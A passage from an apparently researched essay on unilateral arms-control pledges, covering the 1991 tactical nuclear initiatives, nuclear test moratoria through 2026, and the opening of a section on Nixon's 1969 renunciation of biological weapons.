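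The later ranking is more convincing. Powell had pushed for much of the Army portion in the spring of 1991, under the same president with the same advisers, and had lost. By September, the kinds of weapons the United States wanted to discard had also become the kinds of Soviet weapons it most feared losing track of. Koch concluded in 2012 that a return to measures on this scale was unlikely because the political and strategic setting had changed too much in both countries.

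## How the 1991 pledges were kept, and what has been undone

By the end of January 1992 both governments had announced what they would give up, but they had not agreed on a way to verify it. Moving the weapons took months, and destroying them took more than a decade. The United States finished in 2003. Russia probably finished a few years later, but it has never published the numbers needed to know for certain.

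### What the United States withdrew and destroyed

In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas, most of them for NATO, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The United States completed the promised withdrawals in 1992. Corin writes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, an assessment from the early 2000s, that by July 1992 no tactical weapons remained in South Korea and only aircraft bombs in Europe.

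The Pentagon planned to finish destroying warheads by 1998 but moved the deadline twice. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, attribute the delays mainly to funding and limited US capacity to dismantle warheads. The work covered about 2,100 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, all the nuclear depth bombs, and half of the other naval types, according to Young (2016), in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. The Navy stored the rest. By 2001 this reserve consisted of about 320 nuclear Tomahawks, the cruise missiles that Cheney had declined to trade away. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to retire them.

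Even the American figures do not always agree. Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher whose estimates Corin uses, estimated that the 1991 pledge covered 850 Lance missile warheads. But government documents show that the United States had dismantled 1,170 Lance warheads by the autumn of 1997. Presumably some had left service before Bush announced the pledge.

The total American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch writes that the United States made no other cut this large in so short a time. A warhead leaves the stockpile when the military retires it, which can be years before it is dismantled, so the stockpile could nearly halve by 1994 while dismantling continued until 2003.

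Young, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and favors further cuts, attributes most of this drop of 10,413 warheads to the PNIs. He probably overstates their share. Handler estimated that the United States had 7,165 tactical weapons in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001, a drop of 5,495. If all of those left the stockpile before 1995, and all because of Bush's speech, the initiatives would account for about 53 percent of the fall. The 2,100 ground-launched warheads alone account for 20 percent. The true share is probably between these two figures, because the Navy also gave up about half of its tactical weapons. The rest of the fall came from long-range warheads and from tactical types that were due to be retired anyway.

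### How the Soviet warheads reached Russia

At a conference in Alma-Ata on December 21, 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to send all the tactical nuclear weapons on their soil to Russia by July 1, 1992. All three did so on time.

The Soviet military began withdrawing tactical warheads from the other republics in 1990, before the pledges. Corin writes that by early 1991 the only republics outside Russia that still had any were the three with long-range missiles or bombers on their soil. Sokov and Potter mention an attempt by the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist coalition with its own armed wing, to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, so the danger of losing warheads was real. The exchange of pledges in September and October 1991 came after the consolidation had begun, but in time for the three republics where it was politically hardest. Consolidation in Russia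 was the result the Americans cared about most, and it is the best attested because three governments besides Russia's took part in it.

### Checking without inspectors

In October 1991 the two governments agreed to keep each other informed of their progress on the pledges. By 1997 they were doing this through the new NATO-Russia joint council, where they shared only the percentage of weapons each had cut. These exchanges stopped in 1999, after NATO's war over Kosovo.

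A percentage cut shows how many warheads remain only if the starting number is known. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stock in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 warheads, so a 75 percent cut would leave between 3,000 and about 5,400. American officials could therefore have believed every figure Russia gave them and still not known within a couple of thousand how many warheads it had.

Satellites cannot show how many tactical warheads Russia has. They can find missile silos, submarines and bomber bases, which is enough for a fair estimate of long-range forces. But *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly every Russian aircraft, ship and missile that can deliver a tactical nuclear weapon can also deliver a conventional one. Counting launchers would therefore give far too many warheads, and satellites cannot see inside storage bunkers.

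Congress set up a program in late 1991, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors, to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. In Russia it paid for safer railcars and containers for moving warheads, and later for better security at storage sites. Americans working on these projects learned a good deal about how Russia moved and guarded its warheads, but Russia did not let them watch its technicians take warheads apart, so the program never produced a count of the warheads dismantled. The agreement that governed the program in Russia lapsed in 2013.

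The loose term "central storage" also mattered because the Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which had custody of the warheads, had many of its stores on military bases, including naval bases for ships and submarines that could carry the weapons. In 2007 its chief, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, confirmed that Russia no longer had tactical weapons on its ships and submarines, and added that it could put them back if necessary.

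Neither side broke its word on this point. Russia took the weapons off its ships, as Gorbachev had promised, and put them into what it called central storage. But the Americans had expected remote depots, whose distance would have given them warning. A crew can load a warhead from a bunker on its own base much faster than one from a depot several days away by rail, and satellites have less to detect.

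### Did Russia finish?

Russia first set itself a deadline of 2000 and missed it. That year its delegation told a conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's members that it had carried out its initiatives "fully and consistently" and had removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and multipurpose submarines. In 2004 it told another meeting of members that it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75 percent and that the work was "almost complete". It said a lack of money and plant capacity had slowed the work, and the same problems had delayed the Americans.

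Six months later, in October 2004, the Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which it described as a goodwill gesture. In 1996, when NATO was preparing to take in new members, the Russian military had proposed reversing the 1991 pledges if a response was needed, and the president's staff had considered the proposal.

In June 2005 the U.S. State Department complained that Russia had not publicly stated whether it had eliminated its nuclear artillery shells, air-defense warheads, mines and land-based naval aviation weapons. The department did not claim in that passage to have found warheads that should have been destroyed. Verkhovtsev partly answered the complaint in 2007. He said that Russia had finished eliminating its ground forces' warheads, and had cut those of the air force by 50 percent, those for air and missile defense by 60 percent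 and those on nuclear submarines by 30 percent. Yeltsin had promised cuts of a half, a half and a third. If the general's figures were right, Russia had met the air force pledge, exceeded the one for air and missile defense and come close to the one for submarines.

Nobody outside Russia could test these figures. Verkhovtsev also repeated the overall figure of 75 percent and said the pledges had required only 64 percent. If Russia destroyed all its ground-launched warheads and 30 to 60 percent of the rest, ground-launched warheads must have made up roughly 38 to 64 percent of the 1991 stock for the total to reach 75 percent. That is quite possible, but Russia has never published the shares.

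Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely completed its pledges two or three years after renouncing them. If so, it went on destroying warheads after saying it was free to keep them. The State Department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat the 2005 complaint, and in February 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the initiatives, though not legally binding, "remain fully relevant for us today". That October, however, Koch called the extent of Soviet and Russian implementation uncertain.

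### The stockpiles that remain

Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in 2026 that Russia had about 1,794 tactical warheads. That March, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, put the number at up to 2,000. Strategic Command's total for the Russian arsenal was the first the American government had disclosed in more than three decades.

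The two estimates are not independent, because Kristensen's group raised its own largely because of the official one. The group says it does not have high confidence in the result. It also warns that governments and researchers tend to cite each other in a circle, and that much of the public information starts with the American military, which leans toward worst cases. In 2012 another researcher, Igor Sutyagin, put the active Russian stock at about 1,000.

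American numbers are smaller and easier to establish. The Arms Control Association counted about 500 bombs in 2016, including 150 to 200 in five European countries. Russia now has about ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7,165 | 15,000–21,700 | Handler, in Corin |
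| 2001 | 1,670 | 3,590 | Handler, in Corin |
| 2016–2017 | about 500 | about 1,850 | Arms Control Association |
| 2026 | about a tenth of Russia's | about 1,794 | Exchange Monitor; Kristensen and colleagues |

The estimates come from different authors using different methods, so small changes between rows are not meaningful. Differences in method are unlikely to explain the large changes. Russia's stock fell by at least three quarters in the decade after the pledges, and the remainder later fell by roughly half. The stock has been about level since then. Strategic Command predicted around 2020 that it would grow significantly, but it had not by 2026.

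### What each side has undone

Putin has said that Russia has deployed tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A storage site there appeared to be nearing completion in 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues, so it is unclear where any warheads already in the country have been kept.

This reverses the most valuable result of 1992, when Belarus gave up its tactical weapons. It does not clearly break what Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised, because they said which weapons they would destroy or store, not which country the rest had to stay in. In 2005 Russia told the other members of the Nonproliferation Treaty that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory, but it did not promise to keep them there.

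The type of weapon matters more. Yeltsin's unconditional pledge left Russia half of its air-launched tactical weapons, so a Russian bomb in Belarus is consistent with its wording. A warhead for the Iskander, a short-range ground-launched missile that Russia has supplied to Belarus, may not be allowed, because Gorbachev promised to eliminate all nuclear warheads for tactical missiles. If Russia kept some of those warheads, it broke that pledge. If it built new ones, it defeated the purpose of the pledge, but the wording covers the old warheads more clearly than it rules out new ones. Corin had already noted that nothing in the initiatives stopped either side from developing a new type.

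Putin also told his Defense Ministry in December 2024 that Russia should keep its tactical nuclear forces on constant alert. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia keeps warheads on the launchers in normal times.

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, called for two new naval weapons. The first, the W76-2, is a low-yield version of an existing warhead for the Trident missile, with explosive power in the range of many tactical weapons. The Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed it. Bush's 1991 pledge covered attack submarines but not missile submarines, as he had told Gorbachev by telephone. In January 1992 he also said that the United States would stop making new warheads for submarine missiles. The W76-2 breaks neither promise, because it is carried on missile submarines and is a modified warhead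 rather than a new one. Russia's statement that the 1991 pledges remained relevant was part of its reply to the same review.

The second is a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, a successor to the Tomahawks retired in 2010. The review expressed hope that it might give Russia a reason to negotiate over tactical weapons. Congress has funded the missile, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 required the executive branch to make it operational, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)*.

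On December 22, 2025, President Donald Trump went further and pledged to put the missile on a new class of 20 to 25 battleships, according to Exchange Monitor's *Trump says new battleship class will carry SLCM-N* (2026). The U.S. Navy lists it among the ships' weapons. Construction of the first ship is due in the early 2030s, according to Small Wars Journal's *Department of War Announces New Class of Battleship* (2025), and the class may be changed or canceled before then. The class was still in the Navy's shipbuilding plan in May 2026. But John Phelan, who stood beside Trump at the announcement as Navy secretary and has since left the post, publicly questioned some of the assumptions behind the plan, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy’s Trump-class nuclear battleship plan draws questions over cost*.

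Developing the new sea-launched nuclear missile does not break Bush's 1991 pledge to keep tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. The pledge applied in normal circumstances, not in a crisis, so carrying the missile on routine patrols would break it, whether on a submarine or a battleship. In October 2026 no ship or submarine carried the missile.

Critics of the plan cite the 1991 withdrawals. Defense One's *Trump's new 'battleship' should not carry nukes* (2025) recalls that Bush withdrew the Tomahawks, and quotes Trump saying, ten months before the announcement, that there was no reason to build brand-new nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg, who was a senior Pentagon policy official when the 2018 review came out, replies in *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (2026) that opponents of putting the missile on surface ships misread the history.

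How quickly a government can reverse a withdrawal depends heavily on what it does with the weapon afterward. Until 2010 the United States could have returned nuclear Tomahawks from storage to its ships and submarines. Once it had retired them, it had to develop and produce a new missile, which was still in development eight years after the 2018 review. Russia kept some of its naval warheads on the bases where its ships are, so it may still be able to return them to service within days.

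### Far better than nothing, or not good enough

The American officials who took part in the initiatives consider Russia's incomplete matching far better than nothing. Sokov and Potter also call the initiatives a success. They credit the initiatives with cutting tactical weapons by at least 25,000, more than any treaty has, and argue that the cuts survived changes in the political climate.

Their total depends on a high estimate of the Soviet stock. Corin puts the number withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000, and the estimates in the table through 2017 give a range of about 20,000 to 26,500. All of these figures are very large. The claim about the political climate has held up for the number of Russian weapons, which did not rebound after Kosovo, the 2004 renunciation or the invasion of Ukraine, but less well for where Russia keeps them.

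Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert and then a member of the Duma, said in 1999 that the warheads Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to destroy would have become obsolete and been dismantled anyway. This is a serious objection to counting every warhead as an achievement of the initiatives, and it also applies to some American weapons. It is less persuasive about the 1992 withdrawals, because without them aging warheads would have stayed in Ukraine until they were retired.

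Others object that the pledges lacked verification. Corin writes that, as a result, neither side can be sure what the other has done, either can quit without notice, and the uncertainty has led to accusations. He does not claim that it led either government to stop making cuts, and there is no sign of that in the record.

Both camps can cite the same numbers. In 1991 the Soviet Union had two to three times as many tactical weapons as the United States, and today Russia has about ten times as many. By that ratio, the United States came out of the exchange worse. But the gap has shrunk from between 8,000 and 14,500 weapons in 1991 to about 1,600 now. The size and security of the Russian stock mattered more than the ratio to the United States, which had decided that it did not need its own tactical weapons. Allies within range of the remaining Russian weapons may reasonably disagree.

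When the U.S. Senate approved the New START treaty on long-range weapons in December 2010, it required the president to certify that he would seek talks with Russia within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The talks were to address the disparity in tactical stockpiles and to secure and reduce tactical weapons "in a verifiable manner", which the 1991 pledges had not required.

In 2005 Russia said it would discuss tactical weapons only if the United States first removed its bombs from Europe. It has since rejected American efforts to negotiate limits, and describes the weapons as an offset to NATO's conventional superiority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. A treaty would not have guaranteed compliance either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was binding and had inspections for its first thirteen years, but in 2014 the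 United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the treaty, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

Moscow has generally wanted written agreements more than Washington has. In November 2001 President George W. Bush proposed that the two countries cut their long-range arsenals without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives as the model. Putin agreed to match the cut but asked for a treaty, and they signed a very short one the following May. Sokov and Potter note that Gorbachev's 1991 reply also proposed negotiating a legally binding and verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, a proposal most accounts omit. The United States was not prepared to start those talks, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months.

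## Nuclear test moratoria since 1958

A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground on other continents, so outsiders can check a halt to nuclear testing far more easily than count warheads in Russian bunkers. Main nuclear powers have declared halts to testing three times. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in the autumn of 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The Soviet Union stopped alone in August 1985 and resumed in February 1987. The third halt began with the last Soviet test, in October 1990, and the last American one, in September 1992. It was still holding in November 2026, a year after President Trump said he would end it.

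### The halt of 1958 to 1961

President Dwight Eisenhower halted American tests from October 31, 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. Britain joined him, the Soviet Union stopped within days, and the three governments began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. They never agreed on written terms for the halt. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

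The talks stalled over underground tests. Scientists could not reliably tell the smaller ones from earthquakes, and Washington wanted inspectors to check doubtful cases. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the surface nuclear testing moves underground* (2023), the Soviets opposed inspections because they feared inspectors would learn how far Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear lessons unlearned* says the weapons establishments were meanwhile pushing hard to resume testing. Britain seems to have been an exception, since Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found no strong lobbying for tests from the British military or atomic scientists.

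The United States was preparing to test before the Soviet Union announced anything. On August 7, 1961, President Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, presumably of explosive force. The next day his national security adviser asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of declassified documents, includes both papers.

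The Soviet Union was much further along. It announced on August 31 that it would resume testing, and tested the next day. American intelligence analysts examined its reasons a week later in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*. Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing for tests, and Moscow had shown no interest in a ban since early spring. The analysts thought the Soviets might also want to test weapons they had stockpiled untested. When Washington and London proposed an immediate stop, the Soviet delegate in Geneva read out his government's earlier statement in reply.

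A 1985 White House statement on the Reagan Library website put the Soviet series at "some 40 explosions over a period of several weeks". American estimates put two of the October explosions at 30 and 50 megatons. The larger one was equivalent to more than 3,000 Hiroshima bombs.

Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. He said that Moscow had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Real Time 1960s. The first American test was small, and the United States did not begin its own large series in the Pacific until April 1962, more than seven months after the first Soviet explosion.

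The United States resumed testing, as Schelling had expected, but that prospect had not deterred the Soviet government, which by then wanted tests more than it wanted American restraint. That restraint was worth less to Moscow because France, an American ally, had never joined the halt and had tested as recently as April 1961. Resuming by surprise gave the Soviets a head start of limited value, since the analysts thought it very unlikely that newly tested designs would reach Soviet forces within a few months.

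The Soviet test series left U.S. officials with a lasting concern that a moratorium could end with little warning. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*. When the Senate considered the limited treaty that followed Kennedy's 1963 halt, his administration promised to keep the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly. In 1985 Reagan's White House was still citing the Soviet series as proof that moratoria "cannot be counted on" to improve security.

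### Gorbachev's halt of 1985

The 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground and made them routine, which helped both countries develop new weapons, as the National Security Archive notes. In 1974 they signed a second treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Ten years later the U.S. Senate had still not approved it, because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

In April 1985 the Soviet Union said it was ready to stop all tests from August 6 if the United States did the same. *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* (Los Angeles Times) reported that a private American group, the Center for Defense Information, had proposed a worldwide ban to Reagan the year before, and that the State Department had rejected it. On July 29 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing even without American agreement. *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (Associated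 Press, 1985) reported that the halt would run from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, until at least January 1, and that he had invited the United States to join.

According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, Reagan said the United States would join a permanent test ban only after catching up with Soviet weapons. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* said Moscow had stopped testing only after finishing its tests for 1985. If so, the first five months of the moratorium barely set back the Soviet program, and an American halt on the same dates would have set back the American program more.

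The administration also wanted tests for its planned missile defense, known as Star Wars. American officials said only that they needed some tests for it, so the Atomic Heritage Foundation probably overstates the effect when it writes that joining the halt would have stopped its development altogether.

Verification was the most public reason for refusing, but the argument mixed up two problems. A complete halt can be verified by detecting whether an explosion took place. Verifying the 150-kiloton limit also requires measuring the explosion's size, which is harder because the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. Reagan wanted to solve the second problem first and invited Soviet observers to a test in Nevada. Gorbachev replied that he favored verifying an end to tests and opposed continuing them with observers present.

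On December 5 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Moscow had refused for 25 years to open its most sensitive military sites to foreigners, Time noted, and the offer was vague. Reagan did not join the halt but proposed that experts from both sides discuss verification.

In 1986, before the two governments had agreed on monitoring, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By that summer American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometers of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. With no Soviet tests to record, they learned mostly about background noise and how seismic waves travel through the local rock. But their presence weakened the claim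 that Moscow would never allow foreign monitoring on its soil.

Gorbachev extended the halt four times. In January 1986 he extended it to March 31, and in March he promised not to test until the United States did. The White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, replied that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of the American deterrent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. The United States tested on April 10. The Soviet news agency announced the end of the halt the next day, but after the Chernobyl reactor accident later that month Gorbachev extended it to August 6. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* counted 15 American tests between the start of the halt and that summer.

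In August 1986 Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium once more, to January 1, 1987, and called the decision "as much political as military" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). FBIS (1986), a U.S. government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he was mainly addressing West European and American critics of Reagan. The United States conducted its first test of 1987 on February 3, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

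Osgood had advised continuing initiatives for a considerable time even if the rival did not respond at once. Gorbachev continued his halt for almost 19 months, presumably because it had few drawbacks for him at first and the publicity was useful. The United States did not match the halt even when he offered inspections, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle. It wanted to keep testing and would have been worse off even under a halt that both sides kept perfectly. In the first mover's calculation, *b* was negative for the United States. Gorbachev's offers did help with the narrower dispute. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the 150-kiloton treaty entered into force in 1990.

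### How the third halt began

According to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, the Soviet Union carried out its last test on October 24, 1990, setting off eight charges in the Arctic with a combined yield of 70 kilotons. Gorbachev declared a one-year halt in his October 1991 package, and Yeltsin later extended it. The United States kept testing until September 23, 1992, so Soviet and then Russian restraint again went unmatched for almost two years.

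This time Congress made the United States reciprocate, by putting a testing moratorium into a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush had little choice but to sign it, though TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* credits him with imposing the moratorium in October 1992. The law halted tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more for limited purposes such as checking safety, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and never conducted any of the 15 permitted tests. Britain had been testing in Nevada since 1962, so the American halt stopped its tests too.

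This was the kind of conditional restraint Schelling had described, but Congress put it in a law, which is harder to reverse than a speech. The law specified in advance which event would allow the United States to resume testing.

France and China continued to test until 1996, while negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Geneva conference required consensus but did not reach it. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty instead, on September 10, 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

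The treaty has not entered into force, because all 44 listed countries must ratify it and only 35 have. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself in the same position as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*.

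Robert Floyd, head of the organization preparing to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, argues that the 188 countries that have signed it are already committed to its purpose. This is doubtful for the United States, because a state that makes clear it will not join a treaty is arguably no longer bound by its signature. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

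Still, countries have largely behaved as if the treaty applied. *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (Africanews, 2026) reported that they carried out more than 2,000 tests before it opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterward. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the time since the last nuclear explosion passed the previous record, which ran from Pakistan's last test to North Korea's first.

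### Why it has lasted

The treaty's monitoring network began operating without the treaty in force. More than 90 percent of its 337 planned stations and laboratories were ready by November 2026. The network records vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. All the signatories can see the data, so they can check an accusation of testing against more than the accuser's own intelligence.

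In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Floyd told Черненко that the monitoring network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere on earth. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb was about 30 times larger than the present threshold. Russia hosts 32 of the network's sites. It completed the last of them in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification of the test ban treaty, and has continued to send the data to Vienna.

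Stopping nuclear tests also became easier. The United States replaced them with computer simulation and with subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. By the count Lendon cites, the United States had carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and both could check their computer models against the results. After the Cold War, they also had fewer new warheads to design and test.

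A mutual halt even protects the American lead. China has tested only 45 times, so it would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would. Experts made this argument when Trump proposed resuming tests, agreeing that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). The prospect of other countries testing in response therefore deters the United States more than it deterred the Soviet Union in 1961.

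| | 1958–1961 | 1985–1987 | Since 1990–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the other side tests | A delay of several months in weapons work | Small at first, then growing as the United States kept testing | Small for a time, because simulation continues |
| What outsiders can see | Large tests, but not all small underground ones | Most tests, with a dispute over measuring their size | Any test of 500 tonnes or more |
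| Time needed to resume | One day for the Soviets after secret preparation; two weeks for a small American test | Less than a month for the Soviets | Probably much longer for a full test, after three decades without one |
| What the parties wrote down | Separate declarations | A Soviet declaration with changing end dates | National declarations, an American law and a treaty not yet in force |

Visibility and the low value of further tests together help explain the difference. Visibility alone cannot, since everyone could see the Soviet explosions of 1961 and the American ones of 1985 and 1986. A government that gains little from testing has reason to keep its moratorium, and it can use the monitoring network to check that others aren't gaining much either, at least from larger explosions.

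### The American threat to resume

On October 30, 2025, minutes before meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump wrote that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programs. It was not clear what he meant. Putin had announced the day before that Russia had tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Poseidon is a delivery system, and the test did not involve a nuclear explosion. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify what Trump meant.

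On November 5 Putin ordered the Russian military to begin preparing for tests, according to Lendon. Russia has maintained that it would test only if the United States or another country tested first. HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”* reported that in February 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned of a domino effect and said that Washington would bear all the responsibility.

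US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said on February 17, 2026, that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion in neighboring China on June 22, 2020. He thought China had set it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that Yeaw wanted the United States to match such tests without returning to the huge explosions of the 1950s. In 2024, the State Department had accused Russia of low-yield tests. China called the charge against it "outright lies", and Russia also denies testing.

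The public evidence so far does not settle the matter. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site and no conclusive proof of an explosion. Floyd said that his organization had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But American officials put the yield at ten tonnes, a fiftieth of the smallest yield the organization's network can reliably detect, so the lack of a detection is weak evidence either way. Inspectors could look for traces on the ground, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. Until then the organization can only rehearse them, as about 250 experts, some of them Russian, did in Namibia in November 2026.

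This weakness comes partly from where the limit lies. The treaty's ban on every nuclear explosion is the all-or-nothing limit Schelling wanted, but the network can check only part of it. Floyd says the network will become more sensitive but will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. If the United States responded to the alleged tests with a test of a few tonnes, outsiders might not notice that either unless Washington announced it. Russia and China would then have to decide whether to respond to an explosion they could not measure, much as Washington is deciding now.

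The United States has also been trying to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests. On September 30, 2026, it set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada for this purpose, according to the agency that maintains American warheads (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the muffled nuclear tests that Washington alleges have taken place in China.

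By mid-November 2026 no country had openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in September 2017, although Trump had said several times that he intended to resume testing. Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organizations in Vienna, said Russia was keeping its moratorium and would respond to any test by others. On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention testing.

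## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defense. He set no conditions for the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its own program for most of the next two decades. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test on another continent, but they cannot detect a plant growing anthrax, which may look like a vaccine factory from outside.

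### Why Nixon gave them up

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered a study of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, which no administration had reviewed for more than 15 years. The study took over six months and drew on the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and outside scientists, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). It found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a major attack, and Nixon warned that biological weapons might cause uncontrollable global epidemics.

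The United States had real biological weapons to give up. The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* lists the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents meant to incapacitate people, and two fungi for destroying wheat and rice. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons of agent a month.

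Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, remembers that the armed services did not want biological weapons. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he explains that planners rarely knew what dose would infect a person, so they could not work out how many aircraft to send. They did know the dose for tularemia, because Seventh-day Adventists who objected to killing had volunteered to be infected and treated. Meselson doubts that the military ever formally adopted a biological weapon. He is probably wrong, since Davis writes that it had accepted seven agents by 1969, the same number as on the university's list.

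Meselson's main argument to Kissinger was that a country that could afford nuclear weapons should not introduce a cheap substitute that anybody could copy. He had reached this conclusion after visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, in 1963, when an officer showed him a 10,000-gallon vessel for growing anthrax spores and told him that the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* also finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". On that view, Nixon's renunciation was partly a signal that germ weapons were not worth the effort, which was misleading because secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale.

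The Soviet Union had been learning from the American program for years. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Theodor Rosebury, a scientist in the wartime American program, published books after the Second World War that emphasized spreading germs through the air, which became the main Soviet method. The Pentagon released technical details of its germ bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviets apparently copied them. Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American program before 1969.

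Politics also influenced the decision. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing pressure on Nixon over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. His formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), exempted both from the new restrictions.

### Toxins

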